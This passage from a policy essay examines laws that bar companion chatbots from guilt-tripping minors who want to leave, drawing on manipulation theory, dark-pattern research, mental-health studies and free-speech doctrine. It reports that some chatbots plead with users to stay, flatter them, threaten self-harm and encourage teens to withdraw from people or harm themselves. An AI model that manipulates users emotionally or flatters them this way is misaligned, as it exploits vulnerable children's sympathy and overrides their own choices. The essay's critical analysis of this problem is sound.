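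Noggle's own theory fits well too. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle calls an act manipulative only if someone intentionally influences another person's attitudes, aiming to make them depart from what the manipulator considers appropriate. An operator knows that closing an app abandons nobody, so if it deliberately makes a child feel guilty about closing one, it is producing guilt that it would not consider justified. If nobody intended the plea, Noggle's definition does not apply.

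### Dark patterns and unfair trading

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Mathur, Acar and colleagues, defines dark patterns as interface designs that benefit a service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving" users into decisions that they did not intend and that may harm them. The researchers used software to examine about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances. In one type, called confirmshaming, the option to refuse is worded to make the customer feel bad about choosing it, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price". A chatbot's plea to stay, which De Freitas also classes as a dark pattern, likewise shames the user for wanting to leave.

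California's privacy law, as voters amended it in 2020, defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". A design can meet this definition even if nobody can prove a motive. But the law uses the definition to decide whether a person has validly consented to the use of their data, so it does not itself prohibit a chatbot's plea.

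Federal law is broader, but its test is harder to meet. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A plea that keeps a child chatting for another half a minute probably would not count as substantial injury. Legislators worry about the combined harm of many such pleas and the attachment they may strengthen, which is difficult to prove from any single message.

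A specific statute avoids much of this difficulty. Washington's act makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. An enforcer therefore has to show that the operator broke the chatbot rules, but not that pleading with children is unfair.

### The argument in five premises

The lawmakers' reasons and these definitions fit together into an argument with five premises:

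1. The user has expressed a wish to leave.
2. The plea works against that wish by making the user feel responsible for the chatbot, without giving a good reason to stay.
3. The feeling that the chatbot reports is simulated.
4. The operator gains when the user stays longer.
5. A child is less able than an adult to discount the plea.

If all five premises are true, the operator is using a child's concern for others to override the child's decision, for commercial benefit. Each premise needs some qualification.

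A goodbye gives regulators unusually clear evidence of what a user wants. A viewing record doesn't show whether someone who watched videos for three hours enjoyed it or regrets it, but a boy who types "I have to go to bed" has stated his preference. That preference may not be firm, since people sometimes say "I should go" hoping to be talked out of it, so trying to change his mind isn't always wrong. Asking "Did you set your alarm?" also delays him, but it helps him do what he wants.

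**The plea gives him no good reason to change his mind.** It looks like a reason, and from a person it could be a good one. If a friend says she is having a terrible night and asks him to stay on the phone, her loneliness matters, and she does nothing wrong by mentioning it. When a chatbot uses the same words, his sympathy is misplaced because there is no lonely person to comfort. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the third.

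Legislators take for granted that a chatbot's distress is simulated, and a New York State Senate bill refers to the "mechanical and non-sentient nature" of companions. Some philosophers think that AI systems might one day have experiences, or might already have them. Even if they are right, a character's complaint would be poor evidence of loneliness, because the operator can often replace a lonely character with a cheerful one by changing a few words in its description.

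A plea in trade can also be unfair when it is sincere. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless they buy, even if this is true. The ban covers purchases, so it would not apply to a chatbot that only asks for ten more minutes, but it shows that lawmakers objected to commercial guilt trips long before companion chatbots existed.

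**The operator gains from a longer stay.** Longer conversations help to sell advertising, keep subscribers and provide data. Browning (2026) argues that developers need a steady supply of conversations to make companions more engaging and human-like, and therefore use features such as probing questions to prolong chats. On this view, the operator benefits from keeping even a user who sees no adverts and pays nothing.

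The gain from any single plea is less certain, because each reply costs money and pleading may drive users away. But manipulation doesn't require a profit, since a friend who guilt-trips someone may gain only an evening's company. The operator's interest matters to lawmakers mainly because it gives companies a reason to leave a clinging chatbot unchanged. Brinsa adds that a child's return visits are weak evidence of a product's quality if leaving it feels like abandoning a friend.

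It is plausible that children are less able than adults to discount a chatbot's plea, but researchers have not tested this directly. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, in its statement supporting the New York bill, says brain development and the exploration of identity make adolescents particularly vulnerable. Common Sense Media, which also supported the bill, argues in its fact sheet that children who begin with homework and move on to personal matters are more likely to take a reply as advice from a trusted friend. Neither document compares how children and adults respond to a plea, and the farewell experiments involved only adults.

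An age limit of 18 is easy to write into law, but it treats children of very different ages alike. A nine-year-old may believe that the character is waiting in the dark, while a 17-year-old may dismiss the plea and close the app. The better argument for protecting older teenagers is that they are often lonely or anxious and may have told the chatbot so.

Susser and colleagues describe an early version of this problem. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about using posts and other activity to detect when users as young as 14 felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it did not offer tools to target advertisements based on people's emotional state. A companion app has less need to infer a child's feelings, since a boy may tell it that he has no other friends. If the app then pleaded "You're all I have too", it would exploit what he confided, whether or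 not anyone had planned it.

### Crying characters in apps for young children

Designers used sad characters to influence children before language models could hold a conversation. For *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (2018), Meyer, Adkins and colleagues played 135 apps for children aged five and under. They took 39 from a study of what young children used and 96 from the most downloaded apps in Google's app store. They found at least one type of advertising in 129 of the 135, or 95%. In one doctor game, a cartoon character looked sad and cried if the child declined to buy anything.

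The 95% figure covers everything from banners to teasers for a paid version, so it is not the share of apps with crying characters. A closer measure comes from *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (2022), in which Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues examined 133 apps used by 160 children aged three to five. In 33 of the apps (24.8%), a character urged the child to keep playing or to buy something. The researchers call this parasocial relationship pressure, where "parasocial" describes a one-sided bond with a character or celebrity.

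Some other kinds of pressure were at least as common. The researchers found obstacles to leaving or moving around the app in 61 apps (45.9%), attractive lures in an equal share, including some of the same apps, and invented time pressure in 23 (17.3%). Children whose parents had less education tended to use apps with more of these features.

Both studies counted design features without testing whether a child played longer because a character looked sad, and preschoolers may respond quite differently from teenagers. But the studies weaken Washington's claim that chatbots are "uniquely" able to imitate affection, since a cartoon doctor can make a four-year-old feel sorry for it with a few frames of animation.

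However, the cartoon cries the same way for every player, whatever the child says. A companion can bring up a girl's quarrel with her sister and tell her that it, at least, would never walk out. That ability to respond personally supports Washington's distinction better than the word "uniquely" does.

Washington also exempts video game chatbots that discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A puppy in a farming game could therefore beg a child not to quit without breaking this law, because the legislature chose to regulate open-ended relationships rather than every display of simulated sadness.

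### Fiction, toys and affectionate characters

Novels and games are supposed to make people care about beings that do not exist. A reader who cries when a horse dies in a novel has not been wronged, even though the author made up the horse and was paid for the book. If invented sadness is acceptable in fiction, objecting to it in a chatbot may seem arbitrary.

A chatbot's plea uses a child's sympathy for a character to pressure her over a real decision, whether to go to bed. A novel can also make her sad about what happens to a horse in the story, but it doesn't portray the horse as upset when she closes the book.

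The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, is a harder case. It beeped for food and attention and could die if neglected, and it was designed to make children feel responsible for it. But its maker earned nothing more from an extra hour of play, and the toy couldn't adapt its appeals to a particular child. These differences make a companion app more troubling, but a parent could still reasonably call the Tamagotchi manipulative.

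Supporters of companion apps also point out that warmth is part of what people want from them. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, notes that companions are available to lonely users when no friend or relative is. ITIF also accepts that poorly designed companions can tell users what they want to hear and encourage an unhealthy one-sided attachment.

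A chatbot can be warm without making the user responsible for its happiness. "I enjoyed the story. Sleep well" is affectionate and lets the user leave, although New York's law may forbid even that. The distinction is less clear when a user has asked for a jealous vampire and enjoys his sulking. An adult who writes that character knows why he sulks and can rewrite him, but a 13-year-old who picks him from a menu may not have expected that saying goodnight would start a quarrel.

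Although an operator cannot avoid influencing users who say goodbye to its chatbot, it can avoid making them feel guilty. The operator might argue in its defence that the chatbot has to say something, and that any reply will have some influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Doctors, for example, have to describe an operation's risks in some order, and the order can affect what patients choose. The entry answers this defence with the example of a man on a crowded train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

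### When nobody intended the plea

A plea that a model merely picked up from novels may not be manipulation under Noggle's definition. Some lawmakers have avoided this problem by asserting that companies intend these effects. In the findings of a 2025 California bill, they blame teenagers' suicides on "design choices by companies that intentionally simulate social attachment", as quoted in *Too Much Chatter* (2025). This is too sweeping an account of how clinging replies arise.

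An operator can become responsible for a chatbot's pleas even if they first appeared by accident. If it learns from its logs that its characters plead with users to stay, and leaves them unchanged because they keep people in the app, it has made a choice, even though nobody wrote the lines. An operator that selects whichever reply is most likely to prolong a conversation has also made a choice, because it intends the longer conversation and accepts whatever words achieve it.

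Consumer protection law can also cover harmful effects without proof of bad intent. A philosopher may not call a careless operator a manipulator, but the child feels the same guilt as if the plea were deliberate. That supports requiring operators to look for replies that plead with children to stay and to reduce them. Severe punishment for a single unexpected line would be harder to justify.

### Adults under pressure

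Four of the five premises apply equally to adults, who also say goodbye to chatbots and receive pleas that don't come from a lonely person. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Uber might show drivers who tried to log off the message "you're $10 away from making $330", although the target was arbitrary. The message used these adults' attachment to round-number goals to keep them driving.

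Jon Pincus, who publishes a privacy newsletter, asked Washington's legislators to protect everyone from manipulative chatbots. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he argues that a rule for minors alone amounts to permission to manipulate adults, including people with cognitive disabilities and older people who trust technology too readily. Legislators kept the ban on manipulative techniques limited to minors.

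Pincus is right that the argument also applies to adults. But adults have a stronger claim to choose a clingy companion, and a ban on what they may read raises harder questions about free speech. A law could respect that choice by keeping such behaviour off by default and letting adults turn it on. Limiting the rules to minors is easier to defend as a cautious first step than as a claim that adults are immune to manipulation.

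People can manipulate one another without breaking any law. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that many of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, even among people who would never steal from or assault anyone. Nobody proposes to fine a girl for sulking when her best friend goes home. Her sulk may be unfair, but the feeling behind it is real, she has to live with the consequences, and she can make only a few people feel guilty at once. A chatbot's operator faces no such emotional consequences and can deliver the same guilt trip to thousands of children in an evening.

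### Why disclosure does not settle the matter

Washington requires a notice that the chatbot is a machine at the start of a minor's conversation and at least every hour after that. The legislature also banned manipulative techniques, so it evidently did not expect the notice to be enough, even though an operator can argue that a chatbot that regularly gives it deceives nobody.

A notice corrects a user's mistake about what the chatbot is, but the user may feel guilty about leaving even without that mistake. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself knew that it was not a real person, and the threat still frightened her. People often respond emotionally to characters they know are fictional. If manipulation is a form of pressure, as some accounts hold, a plea can therefore be manipulative even when the user has no false beliefs.

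A ten-year-old who has seen films about robots with feelings may also accept that a chatbot is a machine and still believe that it gets lonely and will miss them. New York's law addresses this by forbidding features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the chatbot's lack of sentience, and its test expressly includes "credulous and unthinking minors". An operator therefore cannot defend a misleading output by showing that a sceptical teenager would not have been deceived.

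Pincus argues that occasional disclosure notices cannot counter a chatbot that constantly calls itself "I", which he considers its most powerful manipulative technique. He gives no experimental evidence for that ranking, and banning the word would affect almost every chatbot. His point about timing is stronger. The plea appears when the child is deciding whether to leave, while the notice appears at set intervals. A girl who says goodnight after 40 minutes may not have seen the notice since she opened the chat.

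## Whether these designs harm young people's mental health

A plea can be unfair to a child even if it doesn't harm her mental health, but lawmakers also say that chatbots do cause such harm. Their argument combines four claims: minors grow attached to chatbots, some become dependent, dependence worsens their mental health, and pleading or flattering design is the cause. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim and gets weaker with each one after that.

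### Attachment

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), the best experiment on attachment, asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15 to read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talked like a friend ("I care, and I'm always here to listen to you"). The other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children rated both chatbots on five-point scales.

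| Rating | Friendly chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically significant. About 67% of the children who gave a preference chose the friendly chatbot, compared with 53% of parents choosing for their child.

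Children who preferred the friendly chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress than those who preferred the neutral one. They also scored 6.4 points higher for anxiety, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The groups did not differ significantly in depression. A friendly style therefore seems to appeal most to children who are already struggling. However, the children spent a few minutes reading about someone else's problem, which is very different from forming a bond with a chatbot, and neither chatbot pleaded with anyone to stay.

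Evidence from real use comes mainly from Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 posts about chatbots that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. In one account, a character acted upset when the user mentioned going away for a while. In another, a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". (The researchers paraphrased all the posts to protect the writers.)

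These accounts are the closest available evidence on simulated distress and minors. They show that some young users feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings. But the researchers could not verify anyone's age. The two accounts also appear separately, so they do not establish that a plea caused the guilt.

### Dependence and attempts to stop

Attachment becomes dependence when it crowds out other people or is hard to give up. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examines 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. In the larger 2026 study, one user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable.

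Some teenagers do become dependent, but these studies cannot show how many. In the 2026 study, 44% of the posts fell under a theme about the costs of dependence, such as guilt, trouble at school or loss of control. That figure is high partly because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse.

Questionnaires could show how many young people depend on chatbot characters, but they often measure reliance on AI more broadly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scale with eleven statements. Four are about withdrawal, such as feeling restless when unable to use AI, while others are about trouble completing work without it. A boy who can't write an essay without ChatGPT might therefore score as high as one who can't sleep until he has said goodnight to a chatbot character.

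Ambrose, of the think tank ITIF, tells policymakers not to promote an "addiction" narrative about chatbots (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). This caution is reasonable as far as diagnosis goes, since the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but no equivalent for chatbots. A teenager can still have a serious problem with chatbot use without a recognised diagnosis.

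Research on what happens when people stop using chatbots is sparse and mostly concerns adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 439 adult users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. By the second survey, 108 had stopped using it. Those who had mainly sought companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. Heavier users were more likely to continue, and the odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. The researchers did not ask how many people had tried to stop and failed.

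A character can also change or disappear without the user choosing it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences*, a systematic review, includes studies of Replika users who grieved after updates altered their companion or wiped its memory. The studies mostly involve adults, but they raise a concern about suddenly cutting off a teenager who is attached to a character.

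No study in this literature reliably estimates how many teenage users have tried and failed to cut down their use. This gap matters because a plea to stay is most likely to have an effect when someone is trying to leave.

### Which comes first, distress or dependence

Surveys regularly find that young people who confide in chatbots are unhappier than those who don't. In a school survey described by the University of Ottawa, using AI for emotional support was associated with a 26% higher prevalence of clinical-level emotional difficulties, even after the researchers accounted for loneliness and other differences. For example, if 20 in 100 students who didn't use AI for support had such difficulties, about 25 in 100 of those who did would have them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that Danish high school students who used chatbots socially were lonelier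 and had less support from other people.

Neither result shows that chatbots made anyone unhappy, because lonely teenagers have more reason to seek one out (reverse causation). The Danish students named loneliness and low mood as reasons for turning to a chatbot. A third factor can also cause both distress and reliance on chatbots. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence among adolescents* found that emotional abuse was associated with both anxiety and dependence on AI, and a child who is mistreated at home might well be anxious and also look for comfort in a chatbot.

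Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. The main study of this kind with minors is *AI Technology panic*, in which Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China twice. Their average age was 13. The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which in simplified form consists of two equations:

later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress + error

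later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence + error

The researchers found that adolescents with more anxiety or depression later became more dependent on AI, partly because they used it to escape or to socialise. Dependence on AI did not significantly predict later anxiety or depression.

This is the best evidence against the third claim, but the journal received the paper in September 2023, so the data predate most of today's companion products. The adolescents may also have depended on AI for other things, such as schoolwork. Having only two surveys also makes it hard to distinguish lasting differences between teenagers from changes in one teenager over time.

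Reverse causation doesn't rule out harm. A girl may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, then become lonelier because she spends her evenings with it. Nagata and colleagues consider such a loop plausible, but they describe the research on adolescents as mostly cross-sectional, meaning it measures everything at one point in time.

### Trials and long-term studies of adults

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, according to *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of research on young people.

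The trial cannot show that heavy use causes these problems, though people often cite it as proof. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, such as text or voice, and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat, so the lonelier ones may have chatted more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with going without. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that the trial's results for different kinds of use were mixed and that some suggested short-term relief.

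Zhang and colleagues found that adults who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Both links were weak: each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with people.

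The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which changed first. They had also lost 63% of the original 1,182 participants by then, mostly because people had left the recruitment website.

*How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

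The best evidence that AI use can cause loneliness is an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

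The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. But going without AI had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider well-being, which suggests that withdrawal is not a common problem among ordinary users. However, people who felt unable to do without a chatbot would probably not have signed up.

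Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Pleading characters are therefore unlikely to explain the result. If AI makes people slightly lonelier because they no longer ask a classmate for help with homework, a ban on pleas to stay will not prevent that.

A trial in which 183 people used either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days found no overall harm or benefit from the chatbot. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Three weeks with an assigned chatbot may be a poor guide to the effects on someone who has chosen a character and talked to it for a year.

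### Why adolescents might respond differently

Most of these trials involved adults, and there are good reasons to think teenagers could react more strongly. Nagata and colleagues point out that the brain systems behind self-control mature later than those behind strong emotion. Teenagers are also more sensitive to how others treat them. A plea to stay relies on both traits, because the user has to resist an emotional appeal from something that feels like a friend. Mental disorders also most often begin in the teenage years, at around 14 and a half.

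Adolescence is also when people learn how relationships work. Ha, a researcher quoted in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), calls teenagers' moments of social connection "little building blocks" for later relationships. A teenager who spends those years with a chatbot that always agrees gets less practice in handling disagreement. A chatbot that pleads at every goodbye might also teach teenagers that leaving someone is unkind, though researchers have not tested this.

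Direct evidence of age differences is limited. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, younger children trusted the friendly chatbot more, but age explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) reports a survey of 361 adults. Among participants aged 18 to 24, but not those aged 48 to 54, loneliness predicted finding chatbots easier than people. The difference between the age groups was only marginally significant.

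The developmental argument justifies more caution with minors, but it doesn't establish how much more harm they suffer than adults. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, found documented harm among both adults and minors, and cited the American Psychological Association's warning that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity".

Mental disorders typically begin at about the age when many teenagers start using chatbots, which also makes it harder to identify causes. Some teenagers will become depressed soon after opening an account even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

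### Young people who say chatbots help

Some young people use chatbots because they have no one else to talk to, or no one they trust. A teenager quoted by the Spark & Stitch Institute said young people use AI "because we are lonely and also because real people are mean and judging". In the 2026 Reddit study, one user practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better.

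Survey evidence also suggests that AI companions can both help and disturb teenagers. JCOTS reports that in a Common Sense Media survey, nearly 40% of teenage companion users said they had practised social skills with AI and then used them in real life. About a third had felt uncomfortable with something the AI said or did.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) makes the most striking claim of benefit. It surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 30 of them (3%) said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The respondents were lonelier than typical students. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died or had quit because the app made them worse. Accounts of harm have the same weakness, so the survey still deserves roughly the same weight as those accounts.

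In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant told her AI companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive, and that she felt "really guilty" for not spending enough time with it. The study did not focus on minors, but it illustrates a difficulty for lawmakers, since a relationship with a chatbot can help someone through a crisis and also become a burden.

Better-controlled studies tend to involve specialised products. Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways* describes a study of more than 10,000 teenagers in which using a conversational app designed with clinical psychologists was associated with better well-being over four months. The app was less human-like than a companion chatbot. In another study, cited by JCOTS, chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety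 after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

Chatbots may also reduce loneliness in one way and increase it in another. In a study that surveyed vocational college students three times, feeling supported by a chatbot directly predicted less loneliness. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness (*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*).

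A chatbot can provide these benefits without pleading, but only to young people who have access to it. One user in the 2026 Reddit study said that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor.

### Tests with teenage accounts

Testers who pose as teenagers can show what chatbots say to a vulnerable child without putting a child at risk. Common Sense Media has run such tests with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which specialises in mental health. According to JCOTS, Common Sense Media rates the chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" for young people.

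Chatbots' responses in these tests depend heavily on how the supposed teenager describes the problem. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots tested by Common Sense Media and others offered crisis resources, and that newer models respond much better to explicit statements about suicide. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, the chatbot it tested gave harmful content 44% of the time.

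JCOTS reports that in a 2025 test of 25 products with simulated teenage health crises, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps only 22%. Nagata and colleagues describe another test in which 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots endorsed a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI. This result bears more directly on the concern about dependence than a missed crisis referral does, because the chatbots supported relying on AI instead of people.

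*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations, includes an example of a better reply. A teenager has talked to a chatbot every night for ten months. When the chatbot suggests telling a trusted person about these conversations, the teenager refuses and asks it to say "I love you" instead. It replies that it can't honestly say so because it has no feelings, but that the teenager matters. It adds that there is no need to tell anyone else for now. Some clinicians might think the chatbot gives up on its suggestion too easily.

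These tests used fictional teenagers, so they measure what chatbots say but not how it affects young people's mental health. Surveys can ask real teenagers about their experiences. In a study of 3,466 American adolescents, described by Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and younger adolescents reported such experiences more often. That figure is alarming even if some respondents misread a clumsy reply. But the survey relied on their memories without checking the conversations, and the figure does not show how many harmed themselves as a result.

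### Why lawsuits cannot give a rate

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine have shaped the debate more than any survey, but individual deaths cannot show how dangerous chatbots are on average. The New York Times documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis within a year, according to JCOTS. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) describes a review of 36 cases taken from media reports, in which the most severe outcomes mostly involved adolescents. Reporters may be more likely to cover a case when the victim is young, so this does not prove that adolescents face a higher risk.

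Lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise the rate of suicide among teenagers, because they do not count all similar deaths or all users, or compare users with similar teenagers who did not use a chatbot. About 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, so even if chatbots had no influence on suicide, roughly 64% of teenagers who die by suicide would have used one.

The number of lawsuits could also understate the harm, because a family may never see the chat logs or may not want to sue. Court cases also leave out any deaths that chatbots prevent, since no one sues when a chatbot persuades a teenager to call a crisis line.

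Case records can still show how a chatbot might harm a child. If a log shows a chatbot encouraging a boy's plan to kill himself, the operator has a reason to fix that behaviour even if it happened only once. But a dangerous reply to a suicidal user is weak evidence about whether "I'll be lonely without you" harms the far larger number of children who are just logging off to go to bed.

### Whether pleading or flattery is the cause

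No study has isolated the effect of simulated distress on minors' mental health. Researchers have tested its effect on how long adults stay in a chat and have collected young users' accounts of guilt. JCOTS, which recommends legislation, acknowledges that there is little evidence that any design feature generally causes emotional harm.

The evidence on flattery is somewhat better. JCOTS describes an experiment that randomly assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them uncritically later found talking with people more of an effort and were less satisfied with their social lives. Nagata and colleagues cite other experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a quarrel. These experiments found effects on attitudes and relationships,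 but did not show that flattery causes depression or anxiety, or that teenagers react the same way.

Researchers could study pleading ethically in two stages. First, teenagers could read a short conversation that ends with one of three replies to a goodbye:

- a neutral reply, such as "Goodbye";
- a warm reply, such as "I enjoyed the story. Sleep well";
- a plea, such as "Please don't go, I'll be lonely".

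Without the warm reply, the researchers could not tell whether teenagers were reacting to distress or just to friendliness. They could measure guilt with questions from the Harvard farewell study by De Freitas and his colleagues, which asked participants whether they felt like apologising to the chatbot. Afterwards they would tell every participant that the chatbot had no feelings to hurt.

The second stage would test how pleas affect mental health by removing them, much as Zhao and colleagues removed AI. Researchers would recruit teenagers who already use an app whose characters plead, with their parents' consent and their own agreement. For a randomly chosen half, a filter would replace each plea with a warm goodbye and leave the character and its memory unchanged. The other half would get the same filter eight weeks later. No participant would receive more pleas than before or lose a companion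 they relied on.

Teenagers at immediate risk of suicide would go straight to clinical care instead of taking part. Clinicians would monitor everyone else, and an independent board could end the trial early if either group did badly. The researchers would compare how quickly participants left after saying goodbye, when they went to sleep and how guilty they felt, then look for differences in dependence, loneliness and time spent with friends.

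The trial would have to be large to detect a small effect on mental health. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), the number of participants needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. An effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, 0.10, would require nearly 1,600 teenagers in each group, although repeated measurements could reduce that number. An effect of 0.30 on guilt or sleep would require only about 175.

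New laws will soon limit where such a trial could be run. From 1 January 2027, an operator in Washington, Oregon or New York could not knowingly leave the pleas in place for half of its teenage users, even for eight weeks. Researchers could instead compare teenagers in those states with teenagers elsewhere, before and after that date. But Washington's law also introduces hourly reminders and restricts excessive praise on the same day, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole law rather than of removing the pleas alone.

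## Whether a ban on chatbot pleas restricts design or speech

The lack of direct evidence that pleas harm children could affect whether the new laws survive in court. The US First Amendment limits how far federal and state governments can restrict speech. If "Don't go, I'll be lonely" counts as speech, a state that forbids a chatbot to write it to a child will need strong proof of harm and a narrow rule. The state can regulate the plea much more freely if it is a product feature, comparable to a faulty seat belt.

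### How courts test a restriction

Courts choose a test based on what a law restricts, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains. A law that applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, which means judges presume it unconstitutional until the state proves otherwise. A content-neutral law, which burdens speech regardless of its message, faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy.

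| What the law restricts | Test | What the state must show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, because of its message | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | No chatbot may discuss religion with minors |
| Speech, whatever its message | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no substantial burden on more speech than necessary | No chatbot may message minors after midnight |
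| Conduct or features that express nothing | Rational-basis review | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | Every chatbot app must have a working log-out button |

### The case for treating a plea as speech

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. A companion chatbot also consists largely of character, dialogue and interaction, so an operator can argue that the First Amendment gives the same protection to a chatbot character that pleads with a child to stay.

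The Court also demanded proof of harm. California relied on studies linking violent games to aggression, but the justices found that the studies showed only correlation. They also found that the effects were small and no different from those of other media. A state that defends a distress provision on mental health grounds would have a similar problem, because no study has isolated the effect of pleas on minors.

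Although a chatbot has no constitutional rights, its users do, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that restricting a chatbot's output also restricts their freedom to receive information. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that letting the government decide which outputs are allowed would be worse than treating it as speech. If AI output had no constitutional protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

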